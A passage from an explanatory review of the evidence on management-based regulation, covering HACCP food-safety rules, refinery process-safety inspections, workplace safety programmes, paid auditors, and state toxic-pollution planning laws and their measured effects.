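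The agency did not expect its ordinary inspectors to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound, because they lacked the training. It had begun hiring specialists for that work, but in May 2002 it had only 32 of the roughly 500 that one official thought it might need. In the district run from Alameda, California, two specialists were responsible for more than 500 plants, and an official there expected a full review to take at least four years.

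Enforcement was also slow. Suspending inspection at a plant stops production, but the agency usually put the suspension on hold, often on the same day, so that the plant could keep operating while it fixed the problem. The agency's guidance limited these holds to 90 days, but of the 30 cases GAO examined, it closed only one within that time, and the average was 316 days. Coglianese and Lazer treat HACCP as a rule that requires the government to enforce both the planning and the follow-through, and in these years the government enforced neither very firmly.

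The system was still new in these years, especially for the smallest plants. The Department of Agriculture accepted the recommendations but said it was already making many of the changes.

### Seafood

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied HACCP to seafood in 1997 and inspected every firm on its list at least once over the next two years. Its results therefore represent the seafood industry better than the reviews of 47 troubled meat plants represent the meat industry, although the FDA's list of firms was incomplete.

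According to GAO's *Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers* (2001), the FDA inspected 2,470 products in 1999 that needed a HACCP plan. For 542 of them, or 22%, the firm had no plan. For another 1,080, the plan had serious deficiencies, such as a missing hazard or no adequate limit at a critical control point. The other 848, about a third, had a plan that passed. In the industry's defense, the FDA noted that it graded strictly, failing a plan if any one of its five main components was inadequate. The share of plans that passed had also risen from 31% in 1998 to 44% in 1999.

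It was harder to tell whether firms followed their plans. Inspectors visited unannounced about once a year and chose one or two products to examine. In about 48% of cases in the three districts GAO studied, the firm was not processing the chosen product on the day of the visit. The inspector then reviewed the paperwork and usually did not come back.

Even so, in about 21% of inspections of products with plans, inspectors found that the firm was not monitoring properly, and in 31% they found that its monitoring records were inadequate. The 21% figure is probably too low, because an inspector who sees only the logs can easily miss invented entries.

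### Oil refineries

The most thorough check on compliance with a management-based rule was at American oil refineries. Between 1992 and 2007, refineries had more fatal or catastrophic chemical releases than any other industry covered by PSM. One was the 2005 explosion at Texas City, Texas, which killed 15 workers. In June 2007, OSHA began a programme of planned refinery inspections, the last of which finished in 2011. It told inspectors to put implementation ahead of documentation.

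*OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Marshall 2012), a presentation by the agency's PSM coordinator, reports that each refinery inspection took about 1,000 hours, compared with 25 for an average OSHA inspection. The refinery inspections averaged 11.2 citations each. PSM inspections before 2007 averaged 2.3, even though nearly three-quarters of them followed an accident, a complaint or a referral and so should have been at worse sites than average.

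Earlier inspections also covered chemical sites smaller than a refinery, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. But when OSHA ran a shorter version of the programme at other chemical plants, inspections that found any violations still averaged 8.4 citations. Many of these violations had probably existed for years and been missed by earlier inspectors.

The refinery programme produced just over 1,000 PSM citations. The table gives Marshall's count for each element of the standard, with examples from the same presentation and from OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017).

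| PSM element | Citations | Share | Examples of what inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical integrity | 198 | 19.5% | Pipes worn below the thickness at which they should be retired; alarms checked only after they failed |
| Process safety information | 177 | 17.4% | Wrong or missing piping diagrams; relief valves that were too small |
| Operating procedures | 174 | 17.1% | No written procedure for an emergency shutdown; operators departing from the written steps |
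| Process hazard analysis | 168 | 16.5% | 23 findings from a 1996 analysis still unresolved |
| Management of change | 92 | 9.0% | Seven heat exchangers added to a unit with no review of the change |
| Incident investigation | 68 | 6.7% | No investigation of leaks, pump failures or a fire |
| Contractors, audits, training, emergency planning and employee participation | 140 | 13.8% | Problems found in one audit and left for the next |

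These are shares of citations, so they do not show what proportion of refineries broke each part of the standard. They also partly reflect the list of questions OSHA gave its inspectors. OSHA described compliance as highly uneven. *Two BP refineries account for 97 percent of willful violations* (ISHN, 2010) reports an analysis by the Center for Public Integrity that attributed 97% of the industry's flagrant violations over three years to two BP refineries.

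The refinery citations only partly support the sceptics' view that firms produce tidy documents without changing their practice, because many refineries had not produced the documents. OSHA found that many of the citations for operating procedures arose because there were no written procedures at all. Where procedures existed, operators often departed from them. OSHA noted that operators are often the first to realise that a procedure is unrealistic, which suggests that some of them departed from procedures because the procedures were unrealistic.

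The unresolved hazard findings are more troubling for optimists. Inspectors issued 52 citations to refineries that had analyzed their hazards and found problems but not resolved them. Many of the recommendations from these analyses were more than five years old. Some refineries had commissioned repeated studies of whether an explosion could reach their control rooms without resolving the earlier findings.

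Cost does not fully explain the delay, since Marshall described many of the neglected recommendations as needing little investment. Lack of expertise does not explain it well either. In *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs*, a later version of the presentation by the agency's deputy head, Barab (2012) complained that refineries were not resolving findings at the rate expected of "large, sophisticated employers". The rule had made firms at these sites look for hazards, but that was not enough to get the hazards fixed.

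### General workplace safety programmes

Food and chemical inspections measure compliance without linking it to harm. Studies of general workplace safety programmes come closer to making that link, because most workplaces have enough injuries for researchers to count.

Since July 1991, California has required every employer to have an Injury and Illness Prevention Program. Employers must put the programme in writing, survey the workplace for hazards and correct them, investigate injuries and train workers. RAND, a research organisation, published the first evaluation of the rule in January 2012. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011), a draft from autumn 2011, describes the evaluation's design.

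The researchers first compared workplace death rates in California with those in other states and found no improvement after the rule took effect. They gave this little weight because many other things influence state figures. They then studied inspected workplaces, mainly in manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, and used citations to measure compliance. Inspectors cited the rule in about a quarter of all inspections. About 80% of those citations were only for breaking the general requirement to have a written programme. Inspectors cited workplaces for failing to do specific work, such as training workers or investigating injuries, in only about 5% of inspections.

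In two of the three data sets, employers cited only for the written programme had better safety records before the inspection than employers with no violation of the rule. Most of those cited only for the programme ran small, non-union workplaces that had never been inspected. Employers cited for failing to do the specific work had worse records. In the two years after an inspection, injury rates fell by more than 20% at workplaces cited for the specific failures, but the researchers found no effect at workplaces cited only for the written programme.

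This is some of the best evidence that the required work prevents injuries and that the document alone does not, but it has weaknesses. The fall in injuries appeared in data that OSHA collected from larger workplaces but not in the state's workers' compensation data, which had large gaps because employers faced no penalty for failing to report. Workplaces with unusually bad records tend to improve anyway. The researchers left out the year of the inspection and found a fall even where no accident had prompted the visit, which reduces that problem but does not remove it. Citations for the written programme also carried small penalties, so the larger fines for specific failures may account for some of the difference.

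John Mendeloff, who led the study, called the effects "real, but not very large" (Medical Xpress, *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds*, 2012). A large effect at cited workplaces adds up to little statewide because so few workplaces are cited. California inspected 8,000 to 10,000 workplaces a year out of more than 700,000. If 5% of those inspections cited a specific failure, the citations would have reached 400 to 500 workplaces a year, and a 20% drop in injuries there would not show up in statewide figures.

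The inspection records suggest that the rule did not much change what uninspected employers did, which limits how much it could have improved safety in California. Mendeloff and colleagues found that violations fell in the first two years but not after that, and that employers inspected for the first time were no more likely to have a written programme than those first inspected two decades earlier. After an employer was cited, however, inspectors were much less likely to find another violation of the rule there.

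Senior officials told the researchers that inspectors often asked whether a written programme existed and went no further. Mendeloff and colleagues suggested that an inspector who finds an unguarded machine should ask how the employer's programme allowed it, which is close to British practice. This would test the programme against a real hazard.

Norway has required firms since 1992 to run a system of "internal control" for health, safety and the environment. *Systematic Occupational Health and Safety Work in Norway* (Saksvik, Torvatn and Nytrø, 2003) used surveys of firms to follow its introduction and found that it spread gradually over the 1990s, more slowly among small firms. Surveys like these are useful evidence of adoption, but managers have reason to describe their systems generously, and we can't tell from adoption alone whether injuries fell.

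Robson and colleagues (2007) reviewed the wider research on both voluntary and compulsory systems in *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management System Interventions*. Most of the studies reported favourable results, but the reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend for or against such systems, because the studies were few, their methods were generally poor and the systems differed so much.

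Later research has not entirely solved these problems. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a 2022 systematic review, includes an evaluation of a Spanish injury-prevention programme for companies. The reviewers rated its "intervention fidelity", meaning how faithfully people carried out the programme, as unclear, so a reader cannot tell what the study tested.

### Auditors whom the firm pays

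Besides inspectors, firms and the auditors they hire also check compliance. PSM requires employers to audit themselves, and Massachusetts allows a company's own employee to certify its toxics plan. When an outside auditor checks, the firm often chooses and pays that auditor, who then has a reason to find few problems.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured how much this matters. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which already required certain industrial plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. About half of the 473 plants in the trial kept this arrangement. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and independent staff repeated some of the measurements.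 In the second year, these auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

Under the usual arrangement, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

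The trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and supervised all at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. It also concerned emissions audits, in which another person can repeat the auditor's measurements the next week. An audit of a hazard analysis depends more on judgement. Auditors would have just as much reason to please the firm that pays them, and a second auditor who disagreed would find it harder to prove that the first had been dishonest.

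### When a study finds no effect

If injuries do not fall after a safety rule takes effect, firms may not have done the work it requires, or they may have done it without any benefit. A regulator should respond to the first problem with better enforcement and to the second by changing the requirements. But a regulator cannot distinguish between the two using a study that compares only average injury rates.

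An invented example shows why. Suppose a rule raises the share of employers who train their workers properly from 40% to 50%, and that proper training cuts an employer's injuries by 20%. The average effect across all employers is

0.10 × 20% = 2%.

Now suppose that the rule raises the share from 40% to 90%, but the training cuts injuries by only 4%. The average effect is

0.50 × 4% = 2%.

Most studies could not distinguish a 2% fall in injuries from no change, so both rules would appear to have failed. To tell the rules apart, researchers must measure what share of employers did the work because of the rule. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect at those employers, provided the rule affected injuries only through the training.

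A study in Pennsylvania shows how measuring compliance can change the interpretation of a null result. The state gives firms a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified safety committee of managers and workers. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) found that injury rates fell no faster at participating firms than at others. Among participants, however, rates fell more at firms that complied well than at those that complied poorly. The researchers concluded that the programme probably does prevent injuries but too few firms carried it out for an overall effect to appear.

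That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weaker than it looks because firms choose how well to comply. A firm that runs its safety committee properly probably does other things properly too, so its injuries might have fallen without the committee. A stronger test would assign strict inspections at random, as the Gujarat trial did with its auditing arrangements, and see whether injuries fell where more firms did the required work.

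A more recent study of a voluntary safety management programme showed the same pattern and had the same difficulty. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* found only a weak and inconsistent association between enrolling and injury rates. Firms that completed their action plans had up to 14% fewer injuries that kept someone off work, excluding COVID-19 cases. The researchers warned that these firms may simply have become better at handling insurance claims. Some injuries that would once have counted as lost-time may have been recorded as no-lost-time, and the lost-time rate would then fall even if just as many workers got hurt.

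## Whether planning requirements reduced toxic pollution

State laws on pollution-prevention planning are the closest test of the effect of planning by itself, because a law like the one in Massachusetts requires plants to write a plan but does not require them to carry it out. Only some states passed such laws, so researchers can also compare regulated plants with unregulated ones.

### Fourteen states with planning laws

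Fourteen states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. The main study of their effects is *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), by the economist Lori Bennear. She used records from just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants to test whether plants under the rules improved more than the rest, applying the logic of difference-in-differences to many states at once.

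Bennear looked at three outcomes, all taken from the federal Toxics Release Inventory (TRI):

- the total pounds of toxic chemicals a plant released
- whether it engaged in source reduction, which means preventing waste from arising (for example by replacing a solvent) instead of treating it afterwards
- how many different chemicals it reported

Plants under the planning laws had larger decreases in pounds released and were more likely to engage in source reduction. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the research grant behind the study, found that these plants reduced their releases "by 30% more" than other plants. The analysis controlled for differences between states in residents' environmental preferences and in other regulation, for differences between plants and between the firms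 that owned them, and for changes over time unrelated to the laws.

"30% more" can mean two things. Suppose releases at unregulated plants fell from 100 to 80. If the reduction at regulated plants was 30% larger, their releases fell from 100 to 74. If the laws left releases at regulated plants 30% lower than they would otherwise have been, those releases fell from 100 to 56. Economists more often use the second meaning for this kind of estimate, but the difference is large enough to matter when we ask how plants achieved the reduction.

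Either way, the result is good evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that plants under a planning law will improve no faster than similar plants elsewhere. It fits the argument that some improvements pay for themselves but are missed until plants have to look for them.

However, according to Stavins and Miller, all 14 states also made plants file public reports on their progress, and four required them to disclose how much of each chemical they used. A manager might cut releases because planning revealed a cheaper process, or because neighbours and competitors could read the report. Stavins and Miller think the reports helped by letting plants compare themselves with others in their industry. The study tests planning and public reporting together, so it cannot separate their effects.

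States also chose whether to pass these laws, and may have been more likely to do so where industry was already cutting pollution. Controlling for residents' environmental preferences reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

In *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, Ramirez Harrington studied a narrower group, the plants of large companies in the S&P 500, from 1991 to 2001. State toxic waste laws reduced releases and encouraged pollution prevention, although the effects varied by policy instrument. Plants in states with reporting requirements and mandatory planning adopted more prevention measures. This supports Bennear's second finding with a different sample and statistical method, though large companies have more staff for planning and more reputation to protect than a typical plant.

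### Releases that disappear from the records

All the outcome data in these studies come from forms that the plants fill in themselves, and a plant that drops below the reporting threshold for a chemical can keep releasing it without reporting it.

Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in 1992. In 1993 it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has fallen below the reporting threshold. The plant's apparent improvement depends almost entirely on how much of the second chemical a researcher assumes it still released.

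| Assumption about the second chemical | Total releases in 1993 | Fall since 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases stopped | 495 pounds | 50.5% |
| Releases fell by 5%, the average for all plants | 970 pounds | 3% |
| Releases did not change | 995 pounds | 0.5% |

Agencies, campaign groups and academics implicitly make the first assumption whenever they add up the reported figures.

The researchers could estimate how much this matters in Massachusetts, because the state's reporting form has an optional question about why a plant stopped reporting a chemical. Plants answered it about a third of the time, and about two-thirds of the answers were that the plant still used the chemical, but in an amount below the threshold. The researchers used these answers, and how close each plant had been to the threshold, to predict the reasons of plants that did not answer. They concluded that up to 40% of the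 apparent decline in Massachusetts's releases might come from plants dropping below the threshold.

The 40% is a worst case, because it assumes that a plant keeps releasing the same amount of the chemical forever after it stops reporting. If we count only the plants that gave the threshold as their reason for stopping, the maximum is about 15%. Dropping below the threshold can also be an achievement, since the purpose of the Massachusetts act was to get plants to use less of these toxic chemicals, but it doesn't show that the plant is releasing less.

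This could create an apparent effect in Bennear's study if plants subject to planning laws dropped below the thresholds more often than plants elsewhere. They might well have, because a plant that uses less than the threshold amount can avoid both the planning requirement and the reporting form.

If the laws mainly led plants to stay just below reporting thresholds, regulated plants should have started reporting fewer chemicals, which is Bennear's third outcome. Bennear highlights a larger fall in pounds and a greater likelihood of source reduction, but not a drop in the number of chemicals. Thresholds are therefore less likely to explain the whole result. They could still explain part of it, since one dropped chemical can account for a large share of a plant's pounds.

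The check also doesn't address errors in the numbers that plants continue to report, such as an apparent fall in releases that comes only from a new way of estimating them. The source-reduction figures have a similar weakness, because a plant that has just written a plan about source reduction may be more likely to recognise something it was already doing as source reduction and report it.

### The Massachusetts figures

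Massachusetts has claimed that toxics use fell 41% and emissions fell 87% under its act. These figures are the most impressive in the literature on planning laws, but they provide some of the weakest evidence on whether the laws work.

These figures compare the state only with its own past, and many New England states without such a law also cut emissions faster than average. Some of the 87% cut would therefore probably have happened anyway, perhaps because the region was losing its dirtier industries or because federal air rules were getting stricter. The 41% figure is even harder to interpret, because most other states have no data on chemical use to compare it with.

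The thresholds may also exaggerate the fall in emissions. If 40% of the reported fall came from plants that had merely stopped reporting, the real fall would be about 52% instead of 87%. That would still be a large improvement, but these figures don't show how much of it was due to the planning.

Bennear's estimate is smaller than the state's claim but deserves much more weight, because it subtracts the change in pollution at plants not subject to a planning law.

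### Assistance, fees and the 1990 federal act

Most states have also tried to reduce toxic releases without requiring plans. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, grouped state pollution-prevention programmes into six types: technical assistance, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. They followed 6,486 manufacturing plants that reported to the TRI every year from 1988 to 2003 and found that adopting a state programme reduced an average plant's releases by 11% to 15%.

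Bui and Kapon's study helps in interpreting Bennear's result, but it is not a second test of planning laws because it did not single out planning requirements. By May 1991, 48 states had some kind of pollution-prevention programme, so most of Bennear's unregulated plants could probably get help or encouragement. Bennear's estimate is therefore closer to the effect of adding compulsory planning and reporting to voluntary programmes than to their effect compared with no programme at all.

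Bui and Kapon took more care than most researchers to separate these programmes from other rules. About half of the releases in their sample, by weight, were chemicals that the federal Clean Air Act also regulates. They found that the TRI wrongly labelled many of these. For example, the Clean Air Act covers all 17 chemicals in a well-known federal voluntary programme, but the TRI marked only two as covered. Studies that relied on these labels may have credited a voluntary programme with the effects of a compulsory one. When Bui and Kapon removed the Clean Air Act chemicals, the estimated effect of state programmes grew.

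They also tried giving every state a false adoption date, one or more years too early, and found no effect. This suggests that plants were not already improving faster in the years just before their states acted.

The evidence is weak because the data cover little of the period before the programmes began. The first usable year is 1988, and 27 states had adopted a programme before 1990. Only about 8% of the yearly plant records come from before adoption. Bui and Kapon estimated an effect of 23% to 28% in states that adopted early, but found no statistically significant effect in states that adopted late.

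Their explanation is that plants in late-adopting states had already learned from plants in the same industry elsewhere, so they had less left to learn when their own state acted. If so, comparisons between states, including Bennear's, understate what such programmes achieve. But the estimated spillovers are very large. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a plant's releases would fall by about 65% if every other state with plants in its industry went from having no information programme to having one. An estimate that large probably also reflects other changes in the industry at the same time.

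In the early-adopting states, average releases of chemicals outside the Clean Air Act were 69% higher after adoption than before, even though the statistical model shows a fall of about 23%. Both can be true because the model uses percentage changes, which give a small plant as much influence as a huge one. In an earlier version of the research, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, Bui (2011) traced a similar pattern to just 15 plants. A programme can help the typical plant improve while a few very large plants push total pollution up, and people living near those plants will care about the amount released.

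In the earlier version, Bui also credited the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 with cutting an average plant's releases by 65% to 76%. The act, a federal law, funded state assistance programmes and made plants add information on source reduction to their TRI reports. The figure can't be right as an estimate of the act's effect. The model represented the act with a variable that switched on for every plant in the country in 1990 and stayed on, so it could not separate the act's effect from that of anything else that changed nationwide. Average releases in the data fell by 66% over the whole period, so the estimate attributes roughly the entire decline to the act.

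Bui and Kapon replaced this variable with the amount of federal grant money each state received. Grants varied between states and years, so they allow a real comparison. An extra $100,000 was associated with a fall of 1% to 1.5% in an average plant's releases the following year. This estimate covers only the grants, and other parts of the act may also have reduced pollution. But there is no longer any good evidence for an effect of 65% or more.

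### When closer monitoring changes the reports

The results for two of the six programme types bear on the quality of the data as well as on pollution. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees raised reported releases by almost 22%, while penalties for not reporting lowered them by about 23%. One might have expected both to lower releases. Plants pay the fees when they submit their TRI reports, which gives state officials another chance to look at the numbers, and the penalties make it riskier not to report.

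A fee probably doesn't make a plant pollute more. Bui suggests that it changes what the plant reports. Officials usually can't check a reported figure, and a plant that knows they are looking more closely has more to fear from reporting too little than too much, so it reports more. Where officials can check the figures, a plant can't protect itself by adjusting its estimates, and closer monitoring may lead it to cut pollution instead.

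The later results fit only part of this account. In Bui and Kapon, the fall under penalties and the rise under filing fees both came almost entirely from Clean Air Act chemicals, which officials can check most easily. Bui's argument would predict this for the fall, but it would predict the strongest rise among chemicals that are hard to check. Perhaps plants had been under-reporting the easily checked chemicals and corrected their figures once someone was reading them.

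The bias in studies of planning laws could therefore run in either direction. A plant that has to map where each chemical goes may discover unknown leaks and report more pollution, which would make Bennear's estimate too low. It may also switch to an estimation method that gives lower figures, which would make her estimate too high. To find out whether its planning rule works, an agency would need some measurements from a source other than the plants, as the Gujarat trial had for its emissions audits.

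### What plants changed

Planning can reduce releases only if plants change something. In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues measured what happens after a plant carries out a source-reduction project, whether or not a law required the plant to plan. They used data on 334,000 projects that 21,550 plants reported to the TRI between 1991 and 2012.

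They made two comparisons. The first compared the targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same plant, which accounts for changes in the plant's production. Releases of the targeted chemical fell by 16% in the year of the project. The second compared it with the same chemical at other plants in the industry, which accounts for new technology and regulation, and the fall was 9%. In both comparisons, the trends had been similar for the five years before the project, and the reduction lasted for at least the next five. Earlier research had suggested that the effect wears off within that time.

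The gap between the two figures may come from substitution. If a plant replaces one reportable chemical with another, releases of the first fall and releases of the second rise, and comparing the two exaggerates the benefit, so the 9% is the safer figure. But some projects work so well that the plant drops below the reporting threshold and disappears from the data, which would make both figures too low.

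The type of project mattered a great deal. These estimates use the first comparison, and the second gave a similar pattern with smaller effects:

| Type of project | Effect on releases of the targeted chemical |
|---|---|
| Changing raw materials, such as substituting a different chemical | −20% |
| Changing how parts are cleaned and degreased | −15% |
| Changing the product's design or composition | −13% |
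| Better operating practices, such as maintenance schedules, record keeping and procedures | About −5% |
| Inventory control, such as better labelling and using materials before they expire | No detectable effect |

Ranson and colleagues sum this up as "you get what you pay for", since the projects that worked best also tend to be more complex and expensive. This is a concern for management-based regulation because the measures at the bottom of the table are largely procedures and records, which are the easiest things for a plan to produce. A plant could adopt several of these measures, describe them truthfully in its plan, and still release nearly as much pollution as before.

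These estimates also allow a rough check on Bennear's. Suppose the planning laws left releases 30% lower than they would otherwise have been. If each project cuts releases of its chemical by 16%, two projects leave

0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71

of the original amount, so a typical plant would have needed about two extra projects for each of its chemicals. At 9% a project, it would have needed nearly four. Plants in Ranson and colleagues' sample averaged only about 15 projects each over 22 years, counting every chemical separately, and that sample leaves out plants that never reported one. Two to four more per chemical, at every regulated plant, is a lot to expect from a law that does not require any.

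On the smaller reading of "30% more", releases in the example at the start of this section ended at 74 under the laws and 80 without them. One ordinary project per chemical would reduce releases by more than that 7.5% difference. This makes an effect nearer the lower end easier to believe, but it doesn't refute the larger figure, because planning may have led to bigger projects than usual and plants can reduce releases in ways they never record as source reduction.

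### A rule that set limits on particular pollutants

Limits on particular pollutants can reduce pollution far more than planning requirements when the regulator knows what to require. The EPA's 1998 Cluster Rule tightened limits on air and water pollution from pulp and paper mills, including chloroform, which forms when mills bleach pulp with chlorine. The EPA predicted that chloroform releases would fall by 99%, and they fell by almost exactly that much.

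This figure is more convincing than the Massachusetts ones, although it is also a before-and-after comparison and some mills had begun to move away from chlorine before the rule. The chloroform came mainly from one step in one industry, and engineers knew how to replace that step, so the agency could predict how far releases should fall. An ordinary trend or a recession would be unlikely to remove 99% of a pollutant and match that prediction. The 87% figure for Massachusetts combines many chemicals from many industries, and the change has dozens of possible causes.

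Research on chlorine manufacturers had similar results. Stavins and Miller report that plants required to disclose their releases were no more likely than others to adopt a cleaner production technology, or to close if they used an old, dirty one. But regulation of the industries that bought chlorine, especially pulp and paper, reduced demand and led plants with the older technology to close sooner.

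Planning requirements still have some advantages over limits. To write the Cluster Rule, the EPA had to understand in detail how mills bleach pulp, and it could hardly do the same for hundreds of chemicals in every branch of manufacturing. A planning law covers all of them at once. Stavins and Miller also note that reductions under a planning law happen where they cost least, because plants will reduce pollution after planning only if they can do it cheaply.

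The same feature limits what planning can achieve, because some of the plants whose problems are expensive to fix may also be the most dangerous, and a law that leaves the decision to them gives them little reason to act. *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, a later review by Bennear and Coglianese, concludes that many flexible approaches "can sometimes work, to some degree", but leaves open whether the gains are large enough to justify using them more. The evidence on toxics planning fits that description. Planning and public reporting together probably reduced releases, by an amount that is hard to determine, and mostly through changes that plants could make without much sacrifice.

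## Whether HACCP rules reduced contamination of meat and poultry

The data on meat contamination are better than the data on toxic pollution, which plants report themselves, because federal inspectors collect the meat samples and government laboratories test them for *Salmonella*. But a comparison group is harder to find, since every plant had to adopt HACCP. The 1996 rule that required HACCP also set limits on *Salmonella*, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The most useful evidence on which part of the rule worked comes from later years, when the HACCP requirement stayed much the same while the limits, penalties and publicity changed.

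### The first results

Large plants came under the rule in January 1998. Over the next year, inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) took 9,161 samples at 199 large plants making four products. FSIS's *HACCP Implementation* compares the results with baseline studies from before the rule. The share of samples with *Salmonella* fell from 20% to 10.9% for broilers (young chickens raised for meat), from 8.7% to 6.5% for pigs, from 7.5% to 4.8% for ground beef and from 49.9% to 36.4% for ground turkey.

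The trade magazine Restaurant Business reported similar results for plants of all sizes from 1998 to 2000. Relative to the baseline, contamination fell by about 20% for pigs, by half for broilers and by 70% for steers and heifers. The 70% drop was small in absolute terms, from 1.0% of carcasses to 0.3%.

FSIS called its results encouraging but thought it unlikely that HACCP explained all of the improvement. It also noted that the samples were not a random selection of American meat. According to WATTAgNet, a poultry trade publication, a Department of Agriculture panel reviewing the rule objected that FSIS had sampled carcasses one way for the baseline and planned to use a different method afterwards. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the change in method.

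The staggered start dates do not provide a usable comparison group, because FSIS began its compliance tests at plants of each size only when the rule took effect there. The tests therefore do not show how contamination was changing at large plants before the rule, or what was happening to contamination at small plants in 1998.

The *Salmonella* limits were also fairly lenient, so they put pressure on the worst plants but gave the others little reason to improve. FSIS set them so that a plant with the average contamination of the baseline years would pass four times out of five. A broiler plant could have 12 positive samples in a set of 51, or nearly 24%, and still pass. In the first year, 88% of the large plants with a complete set of samples passed.

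### Five years under the same rule

HACCP applied to every plant by the end of January 2000, and FSIS did not substantially change its *Salmonella* programme until 2006. If plants were steadily getting better at controlling hazards, contamination should have kept falling between those dates. The table gives the percentage of samples that tested positive, from FSIS figures reproduced in *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009).

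| Product | Before 1996 | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers | 20.0 | 9.1 | 16.3 |
| Pigs | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Steers and heifers | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ground beef | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Ground chicken | 44.6 | 13.8 | 32.4 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9 | 25.7 | 23.2 |

Ground beef and pork carcasses continued to improve, but broilers lost about two-thirds of their early gain. Ground chicken got much worse, although FSIS tested only four to eight sets of ground chicken samples a year. The agency warns against comparing these shares over time, because *Salmonella* varies with the weather, the season and the region. Even so, ground beef and broilers moved so far in opposite directions that HACCP alone can't explain both.

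The longest review, *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* (Williams, Ebel and colleagues, 2020), analysed more than 650,000 samples that FSIS took at plants between 2000 and 2018, and about 100,000 that the Food and Drug Administration took in shops. *Salmonella* became less common overall, but the size and even the direction of the change again differed between products and periods. The researchers, most of whom worked for FSIS, concluded that they could not identify the causes from the data.

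Trends differed even among chicken products. Between 2000 and 2019, contamination fell on whole carcasses, on parts such as legs and wings, and on chicken breasts in shops, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organisation. It rose slightly in ground chicken. Ground beef seems to have kept most of its improvement. FSIS (2021) reported that 150 of 10,477 samples (1.4%) were positive.

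In the same results, about 29% of ground pork had *Salmonella*, after weighting, compared with 6% of pork cuts. Plants had to make ground pork under a HACCP plan, but the *Salmonella* limits covered only whole pork carcasses. The high contamination of ground pork suggests that a plan without a limit may not achieve much. This is weak evidence, though, because there is no baseline for ground pork, and ground poultry was heavily contaminated even with a limit.

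### The Supreme Beef ruling

A court case weakened the *Salmonella* limits while leaving HACCP in place. A plant that failed a first set of tests had to make changes and take a second set, then a third if it failed again. After repeated failures, FSIS could withdraw its inspectors, which stops a plant from selling its meat. Ollinger and Moore report that of roughly 2,050 plants tested through 1999, about 100 failed the first set and 22 failed the second. Only Supreme Beef, a Texas beef grinder, failed all three.

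Supreme Beef sued when FSIS tried to withdraw its inspectors, and in December 2001 a federal appeals court ruled for the company. The law allowed the agency to act against insanitary conditions in a plant. The court reasoned that *Salmonella* could already be in the meat a grinder buys, so failing the tests did not prove that the grinder's own plant was insanitary. FSIS could still test for *Salmonella* and review a plant's HACCP plan in depth after a failure, but it could no longer close a plant merely for exceeding the limit.

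The share of ground beef samples testing positive fell after the ruling, from 2.8% in 2001 to 1.1% in 2005. If the threat of closure had been keeping meat clean, contamination should have risen, especially in ground beef. The share of positive broiler samples did rise, from 11.9% to 16.3%, but the increase began in 2001, before the court ruled.

Limits may still have an effect. Beef producers were under other pressure. FSIS allowed no detectable *E. coli* O157:H7, a more dangerous bacterium, in ground beef, and measures against it can also remove *Salmonella*. Restaurant chains had also begun to demand cleaner beef after an outbreak at the hamburger chain Jack in the Box in the early 1990s. The average broiler plant was still well within its limit in 2005, so the threat of closure would have given it little reason to do better even without the ruling.

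### The one-third estimate

In a widely quoted estimate, Ollinger, an economist at the Department of Agriculture, and Moore, a survey researcher, attributed about a third of the reduction in *Salmonella*-positive samples to "process regulations" and about two-thirds to "management-determined actions."

The process regulations include HACCP and the older rules on sanitation. Management-determined actions are whatever else a plant does to keep its meat clean, such as buying equipment the rules don't require, letting workers correct unsanitary conditions themselves, or signing a contract with a restaurant chain that sets stricter standards than the government's.

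The data cover 342 plants that produced ground beef, broilers, or cattle or pig carcasses, mostly in 2000. For each plant, they include the share of *Salmonella* tests that were positive, the violations inspectors recorded, and the plant's answers to a survey about its equipment and contracts. A regression estimated how strongly each factor was related to contamination, holding the others constant.

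To put the factors on a common scale, Ollinger and Moore calculated what would happen if each one changed by 20%. Take HACCP violations in ground beef. The regression implies that when the share of HACCP tasks a plant fails rises by one percentage point, its share of positive samples rises by 2.114 points. The average plant failed 0.7% of its tasks, and 4.1% of its samples were positive. Reducing its failures by a fifth would therefore reduce its positive samples by

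2.114 × 0.20 × 0.7 ÷ 4.1 = 0.072, or about 7%.

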